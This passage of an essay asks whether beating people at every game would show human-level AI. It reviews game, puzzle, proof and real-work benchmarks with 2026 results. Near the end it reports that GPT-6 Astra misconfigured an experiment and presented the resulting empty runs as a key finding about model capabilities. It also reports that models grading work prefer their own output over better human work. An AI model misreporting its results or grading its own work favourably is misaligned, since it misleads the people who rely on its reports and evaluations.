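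Nobody can run every game, so someone has to choose a sample, and the test then depends on human taste again. Lehman and Miikkulainen want the selection to be "strategically" diverse, which requires an opinion about which abilities matter. Legg and Hutter had already made this criticism of the Turing Ratio, an earlier plan to rate programs by having them compete at many tasks. Its inventors acknowledged that they did not know which tasks to include or how much each should count, and Legg and Hutter count both questions among the central problems in building any intelligence test.

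*AI GameStore* (2026) proposes that the ideal test would include all conceivable human games. It argues that people invent games to prepare for the challenges of life, so games collectively involve the skills that life requires. Copyright, incompatible software and the risk that a model has already seen the games in training make this test impractical, so the paper uses an automated process to rebuild simplified versions of popular games. Because popular games are the ones people enjoy, human preferences determine the choice of tasks, though they don't affect the scoring.

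A person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire in a video game will guess at once that the coin is for collecting, the spider for fighting and the fire for avoiding. The alien engineer has to find this out by repeatedly dying in the game. Giving the rules in full removes much of the person's advantage, which is a good reason to prefer the Gardner test to unannounced video games if the aim is to separate problem-solving from knowledge of people.

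Taking "every game" literally would not keep human preferences out either. Anyone could freeze the program behind Arena's ranking without voters and turn it into a well-specified game by awarding a point for each answer it favours. A frozen detector of AI-written text could become a game of imitation in the same way, with a point for each message it labels human. No one's taste decides the result once play has begun, but to win, a machine still needs to know how people write and what they like. A machine that beats people at every game would have to win these too, so the alien engineer would fail again until it had studied us. The test's designers could exclude such games, but only by deciding which games count.

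### Speed, senses and practice

Canaan, Salge and their co-authors object to the comparison with people. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven respects in which a match between a person and a machine can be unfair:

- what each player perceives;
- how each can act, including reaction speed;
- how much each has practised;
- what ready-made knowledge each has, such as books of openings;
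- how much computing power each uses;
- whether each is subject to fear and fatigue;
- how much each knows about the world outside the game.

The video game StarCraft II shows how much the first of these could matter. A version of DeepMind's AlphaStar that could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from everyone, beat two professional players in private matches. Human players see one part of the map at a time and have to move the view. After DeepMind made the program do the same, it lost a live match to one of the two professionals. One match can't show that the change caused the loss, but the example shows that a claim that a machine beats people at StarCraft needs to state the conditions.

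OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2 received every visible unit's health as data, while a person has to click on each unit to see it. Its reaction time was a human-like 200 milliseconds, but it still interrupted opponents' spells in ways that looked impossible for people. In April 2019 it beat the world champions. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of its competitive games, but one team of people beat it ten times in a row. Those players had evidently found a weakness, so whether a machine "beats people" may depend on whether the people also have a fair chance to learn.

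Practice is the hardest condition to equalise. Schaul and colleagues mention a version of Super Mario Bros. that runs a couple of hundred games a second. At 200 a second, a machine plays 720,000 games in an hour. A person who takes five minutes over each would need 60,000 hours to play as many, or almost seven years without sleep. If "a fair chance to learn" means equal time, the machine gets far more experience. If it means an equal number of games, a machine that learns slowly from each one may look hopeless even though it could master Super Mario Bros. in an afternoon. Both measurements are useful, but they describe different abilities, and the proposal doesn't specify which one "human level" refers to.

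Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest is possible only against a system that is essentially a flesh-and-blood human with human experiences. This is probably right, but a tester can report a useful result without complete fairness by clearly stating the time, inputs and practice each side had. In turn-based games such as chess, perception and reaction speed hardly matter. Each restriction that makes the machine perceive and act as a person does also makes the test more like an imitation game. Speed is an unfair advantage only if the tester wants to know whether the machine thinks as people do, rather than what it can do.

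They also argue that success at a single game can never show that a machine has human-level intelligence, since a program that plays Go extremely well may be unable to play on a board of a different size. Testing machines on every game answers this objection.

### No player wins at everything

A test of human-level AI has to specify which people the machine should match. Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player of all time, might be mediocre at poker, as Scientific American remarks. If the machine has to beat the best person at each game, no human would pass, as with the Strong Turing Test. If it only has to beat an average adult who has just read the rules, ordinary skill at a great many games is enough. These standards are so far apart that "beats people at every game" is almost meaningless unless we choose one. Lehman and Miikkulainen's comparison with the middle of a group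 of players is at least definite.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and deny that people are general at all. They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that plays much better. They think evolution equipped people for the tasks their survival depended on, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that, with the limited time and memory people actually have, a person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

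They also invoke the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, it states that all search methods do equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight, because any gain from a method's assumptions on some problems is offset by losses on others. Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem does not apply to universal intelligence, because their weights are unequal. That is correct, but it makes the weights, and the choice of reference machine they depend on, more important.

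A theorem by Leike and Hutter is a more direct problem for the demand that a machine win every game. Suppose that, given two unmarked buttons, a person would press the left one and a machine the right one. A game could give full reward forever to any player whose first press is left, and nothing to any player whose first press is right. The person would win for a reason unrelated to ability. Leike and Hutter show how to build such a game for any two players, around the first point where their behavior would differ, so no player can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some.

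This depends on the player not knowing what the buttons do and having no second attempt. A machine will press left if it has read the rules or tried both buttons in a learning phase. Both conditions in the proposal, knowing the rules and having a fair chance to learn, are therefore essential. Legg and Hutter's agents are not guaranteed either one.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each, and that specialists will beat it. They conclude that a standard covering everything computable is infeasible. But a test of human-level AI only requires results at least as good as people's, and by their own account people are bad at almost everything outside a narrow range. In a game that no person can win, the machine only has to do as well as people do. The difficult games are the ones people are especially well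 suited to, such as reading a face, where the machine has to match an ability that evolution has refined over a very long time.

Goldfeder and colleagues would drop generality as a goal. They would instead judge AI by how quickly it can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and to fill gaps in human ability. Speed of learning is easier to measure than performance at everything. It also fits the suggestion that a test should use tasks that are new to both machines and people, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

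### Work that has no score

The most serious objection to the proposal is that much of what people use their intelligence for has no fixed score. For example, a teacher works out why a child has stopped trying, a friend advises someone deciding whether to move closer to an ailing parent, or a daughter writes a eulogy. People can do these things well or badly, and doing them well takes a lot of thought, but no one could write scoring rules in advance that everyone would accept. A machine could win every well-specified game and still be poor at these tasks.

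One reply is to supply the missing score, for example by rating a teacher by the pupils' exam results, or a financial adviser by how much money the client has ten years later. Such scores are useful, and a low one would count against a machine. But good teaching also affects whether pupils enjoy the subject and whether they keep reading after the course ends. To combine these results into one number, somebody has to decide how much a child's enjoyment counts. The game is then well specified, but only because its designer has settled a question on which people disagree.

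Legg and Hutter reply differently to the charge that they leave out creativity, emotion and the like. If such a quality measurably affects performance in some well-defined environment, their formula already covers it. If not, it doesn't matter for their purpose, which is to build powerful and flexible machines. This reply works for creativity, since creative players find moves that others miss, but it works less well for advice, which can have many measurable effects without any agreement about which of them count as success. Legg and Hutter observe that the universe has no notion of reward for a particular agent, and they suggest that a more accurate account would have a separate goal system that interprets what happens and gives out the rewards. In advice and teaching, people do that interpreting and rewarding.

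A third defence is that a machine able to learn any game from its rules could presumably learn to teach as well. Lehman and Miikkulainen recall that researchers similarly believed human-level chess would require human-level AI, until a program succeeded by brute force. Learning every game is far stronger evidence than learning one, because no single trick works for all of them. But every game has an exact result, usually known soon, and a machine can replay it from the start any number of times. A teacher may not find out for years whether a lesson did any good, and can't repeat a pupil's childhood to try another approach. A machine could therefore master games before it learns to teach, because the properties that make games convenient for testing also make them convenient for training.

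Even playing games involves more than winning them. One contributor to an online discussion of game-playing machines described a boy and a girl who want to play draughts in the street with chalk and pebbles. They don't have enough white pebbles to fill the starting rows, so they remove a column from the board and the boy gives up two of his black ones. He wins most of the games, so he changes the rules to give the girl a head start. She still loses often but doesn't mind, because she enjoys his company. A program that plays perfect draughts would beat them both, but the cleverest thing the boy did was change the game so that his friend would want to keep playing.

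## Results where scoring is exact and where people must judge

If winning a game and keeping a friend happy are separate abilities, a machine's results on exactly scored tasks should be a poor guide to its results on work that people grade. The 2026 results allow only a rough check of this. Scores on some tasks rose from almost nothing to full marks within the year, so comparing a February score with a November one mostly measures nine months of progress.

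### A hundred games from the app stores

In *AI GameStore*, Lance Ying, Joshua Tenenbaum and their colleagues proposed testing machines on all the games that people could invent and enjoy, which they call the "Multiverse of Human Games". In February 2026 they published results for a first sample. They took the hundred most popular games in each of five categories in each of 15 countries from Apple's App Store, 7,500 entries in all, and added 500 independent computer games from Steam. They kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, then used a language model to help drop any game that takes too long, has no measurable score or demands special knowledge, as poker does. This left 100 games. Another language model wrote a simplified keyboard version of each, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections until it worked.

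In the study, 106 people recruited through Prolific each played ten of the games for two minutes apiece, so about ten people played each game. Seven language models that can interpret images played for the same two minutes of game time. Models respond too slowly for a live game, so the game paused every second while the model processed recent screenshots and its notes and chose its next moves. Including the pauses, the models took at least 12 times as long as people.

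For each game, the researchers set the median human score to 100. They raised any model result below 1 to 1, then took the geometric mean of each model's 100 results, which is the hundredth root of their product. The best model scored 8.5.

That figure combines two different outcomes. On about two-thirds of the games the models made some progress, typically reaching 10% to 30% of the human score, and on the rest they made almost none. Suppose a model scores 30% on 65 games and 1% on the other 35. Its geometric mean is about 9%, but its ordinary average is about 20%. If the researchers had raised low scores to 0.1% instead of 1%, the geometric mean would be about 4%. The figure therefore depends a good deal on how they chose to average, though people score far higher than the models under all of these calculations.

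The models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, which need little coordination, so slow reactions do not explain the gap. They were weakest on games that demand memory, planning, or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves. GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, got less than 10% of the human score, and in the same spring ChatGPT 5.2 did well in the Finnish imitation game. This fits the part of the objection about false passes, because a model that sounded human enough to pass was still far behind ordinary people at learning a simple game.

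### Unfamiliar games, from March to November

Julian Togelius, one of the three researchers who in 2011 proposed drawing games at random, argued in a 2026 paper with colleagues that this weakness is common to every current approach. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* reports their argument that programs trained by trial and error need millions or billions of plays, and may fail if someone changes the colours on the screen. Programs that plan ahead, like those for chess, need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games cannot provide. Language models often depend on software written for the particular game to read the screen and keep track of events, and do much worse without it. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, an interview about a game-playing benchmark he had adapted for language models, Togelius said of the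 models, "They absolutely suck. All of them."

Under his group's proposed standard, a machine should learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without massive simulation beforehand. This defines fair practice by matching a person's hours rather than their number of attempts. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* gives a concrete version, in which a machine must win the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store without having trained on any of them.

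Part of this verdict went out of date within months. In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet and his organisation, ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. One game involves getting through a maze with guards and moving patrols, and another involves lengthening, shortening and turning coloured mechanisms. Chollet (2026) writes that the games avoid language and outside knowledge, and assume only "Core Knowledge", very basic notions such as that of an object. Growing up among people gives a player little advantage in these games, unlike in a video game with coins and spiders, so the alien engineer would start almost level with a human player.

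| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | Below 1% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and found that the models often understood the effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, both in November. Smaller models still fail these games. On 5 November, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% on them and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series. Both tests are scored exactly, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other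 for reasons unrelated to human preferences.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries nothing from one move to the next except notes it chooses to write, and its best score was 62.7%. In the other, OpenAI's own software keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, and the best score was 99.9%. At a low setting for reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, so for this model keeping its earlier reasoning mattered far more than thinking harder about each move. The test conditions changed the result as much as the persona prompt changed GPT-4.5's win rate. But the higher score is the fairer one to compare with people's, because the software only gives the model a memory of its recent thinking, which human players already have, whereas a persona tells the model how to seem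 human.

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could complete the games, because it thought machines would have to explore much more.

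By this measure Astra learns small new games more efficiently than people do, which is much of what Togelius's group thought was far off. This doesn't show that Astra could win the top 100 games on Steam, many of which are long, fast and full of other players. ARC Prize itself says that the result doesn't prove general intelligence, because ARC-AGI-3's games behave predictably and have fixed goals. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models have also improved at a commercial game, the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire. In six months they went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of attempts at its basic difficulty. But players have discussed Slay the Spire at length online, so it tests planning better than learning from scratch. The February scores on the 100 simplified games come from models released in 2025, and they are a poor guide to how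 current models would do, given how much ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen since.

### Proofs with a mechanical referee

Mathematical proof becomes a well-specified game when a program checks it. In the proof-checking language Lean, a position is a list of statements that the player still has to prove. A move applies a rule of logic or a theorem already proved, and the player wins when the list is empty. For example, a player can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2m and 2n, adding them, and regrouping the total as 2(m + n). The checker accepts a step only if a fixed rule permits it, so persuasive wording, which can win votes or fool human judges, doesn't help.

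In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with important consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the Lean proof ran to 17.4 million lines and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026) reports that in the same month Anthropic's newest AI rebuilt a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians have had a proof of Fermat's theorem since the 1990s, but the AI had to supply every step that human readers take for granted. The Riemann hypothesis had no existing proof to follow. Alpoge's part means that the result is not purely a machine's, but there is little doubt that it went beyond what people had achieved in more than a century and a half of trying.

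What people want still matters after the checker has finished. The checker accepts the long and short versions equally, but a reader who took in one line a second without sleeping would need about 200 days for the first and 21 hours for the second. Mathematicians want a proof they can learn from, and a program can count lines but can't tell whether anyone will understand them. Somebody also has to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians mean it, because the checker will certify a proof of the wrong theorem.

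### Work graded to an employer's standard

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, the research group behind the Direct Approach, tested models on its own staff's work. The researchers chose tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and for each one listed what they would look for in an employee's work. A model's score is the share of the list that its work satisfies. At 100%, Epoch would be content to hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the top two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

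*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that when Epoch's staff graded newer models' work by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. No model met the standard on any task, though two of the Claude models matched a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the gap between their hand-graded scores is about the clearest example of the split that the objection predicts. Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict from using GPT-6.2 Astra, writing in *AI #197* that it has the intelligence but took steps back on many forms of usefulness.

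The finding that no model met the standard is a little less striking because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. If tasks are removed once models can do them, models will keep falling short on those that remain. Hong and colleagues point out that the percentages are also hard to interpret, since the models may have satisfied the easier items on each list, and meeting 65% of the items does not mean saving 65% of the time.

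Hong also found that the models preferred their own work to better work by people. This bias seems to be general. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which the more capable models favoured their own output as much as the less capable ones did, and sometimes more. The bias affects the quality of the work as well as the grading, because a model that can't identify why the human version is better has no basis for revising its own.

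Machines sometimes win when people judge open-ended work. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper that compared reviews of unpublished research papers by AI models and by well-paid human experts. An AI judge preferred the machine-written reviews in the large majority of cases, and so did former journal editors who did not know who had written which. The AI judge's preference counts for little if AI judges favour AI writing. The editors may share some of the ordinary voter's liking for long, courteous answers, but they have spent years deciding which reviews are useful, so it seems unlikely that the machines won on length and courtesy alone.

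Freelance work falls between these results. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects, worth $144,000 in all, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that evaluators compare each piece of AI work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in the eight months after the index was launched in late 2025. In early July, at about the time of the 16.1%, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.78%, and Astra has since scored 99.9%. The two kinds of test have differed less in initial difficulty than in how fast scores then rose.

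### A test by doing a job, and a battery of human tests

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026), Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI test, which defines success by human-graded work. The contestant, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work that neither kind of contestant has seen in advance. For example, the judge might train the contestant as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, giving feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

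Ng keeps the best feature of Turing's game, a judge who can try anything, and drops the requirement to deceive. Developers cannot tune a model to tasks nobody has announced. Knowledge of human preferences still matters, but only as far as the job requires it. A call-centre operator, for example, has to notice that a caller is angry and guess what would put things right. The alien engineer would do badly at that job and perhaps brilliantly at a firm that designs bridges. Ng wants to test for AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, but one judge choosing one job cannot establish that. He also doesn't say who decides whether the machine did as well as the professional. For a call centre it might be the callers, and then the result depends on a preference vote.

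*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) relies mostly on questions with right answers. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and a machine needs 100% to qualify as AGI.

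| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

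A typical question asks for the net force on a 2 kg object moving at a constant 3 metres per second, and the answer is zero whoever marks it. Some other items, such as clear writing and natural conversation, need human judges. The battery also tests the ability to work out what other people believe and feel, so knowing about people counts as one ability among many, which seems about right for a definition of human-level AI.

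Tests designed for people are harder to interpret when machines take them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a few hours of testing can indicate many abilities that the tests don't measure. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination we would hardly expect in a well-educated adult. A machine's marks are therefore evidence of the abilities tested and much weaker evidence of any others. Requiring 100% helps, since a machine can't make up for a zero with strength elsewhere, but it doesn't remove the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not trying to predict which jobs machines will take over.

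### Why the scores come apart

By November 2026 the best models had full or nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 and had helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, but they could not produce graphics and articles that a small research organisation considered ready to publish. The objection predicts roughly this gap, but other differences between the tasks could also explain it, so these results don't yet show that the models fall short because they don't know what people want.

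Training may account for much of the difference, since tasks that a program can score are also the easiest to train on. Togelius and his colleagues make this point about programming. They treat it as a game with clear rules and immediate feedback from tests, and say models have mastered it because developers trained them on it so extensively. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from below 1% to 99.95% in under six months also looks like the result of developers having an exact score to improve. ARC Prize does not say whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, so this remains a guess.

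Developers also train models on human approval, but mostly on the quick approval of ordinary users, and Epoch's staff applied a different standard. When Hong and colleagues asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic, it crammed in too much information, whereas Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple chart. A model that has learnt from voters who favour long, heavily formatted answers might well overfill a chart. If so, it did learn what people want, but from people whose preferences differ from those of Epoch's staff. Nobody seems to have tested this.

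Missing context is another possible explanation. An employee knows what the readers already understand, what the group tried last year and what the editor can't stand. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) make the related point that the tasks in three benchmarks of paid work, including the Remote Labor Index, are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not imply that a machine could do the whole job. The peer reviews fit this explanation, since nearly everything a reviewer needs is in the manuscript. So does the data-centre task, on which two models matched a contractor, who presumably also lacks an employee's background knowledge. The overfilled graphic fits it less well, because Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to look at, and a competent designer can usually pick up a house style from examples.

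Errors accumulate over long tasks. A worker who gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time will get the whole task right only 37% of the time if nobody catches the mistakes. If a checker flags each mistake and lets the worker try again, the worker will almost always finish correctly. This is how a proof of 17.4 million lines can be sound in every line. Length is therefore an obstacle for these models only when there is no checker, and most office work has none.

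In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and set the limit on their replies too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This mistake is not a matter of taste. A human researcher would be expected to see an empty reply and suspect the set-up, but no program was there to flag the problem. Hong's November tests found other weaknesses of this kind, such as reusing existing ideas and settling for a first attempt. The same month, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), but noted that its remaining gaps are no longer simple errors and so are harder to describe.

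That leaves fewer failures for knowledge of preferences to explain. The overfilled graphic is one. Another, at least in part, is the models' trouble in picking out the key findings of a piece of research, because a finding's importance depends on who will read it. The models' preference for their own work over better human work also counts, if "better" means better for Epoch's purposes. The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could come from a difference in this kind of judgement or in how carefully the models check their own work, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

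Separating these explanations would require keeping the task the same and changing only the scoring. The building game Minecraft comes close to allowing this. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, contrasts game benchmarks that have standard scores with BASALT, a set of Minecraft tasks whose results people compare because nobody could easily write a scoring rule. Building a house that suits its village is one such task, while a program can score whether a player has dug up a diamond. Both tasks use the same world and controls, and a tester could match them for length and practice. If a machine found diamonds as quickly as any player but people still ranked its houses last, then length, missing context and clumsiness with the controls could not be the reason, and the result would be the clearest evidence for the objection.
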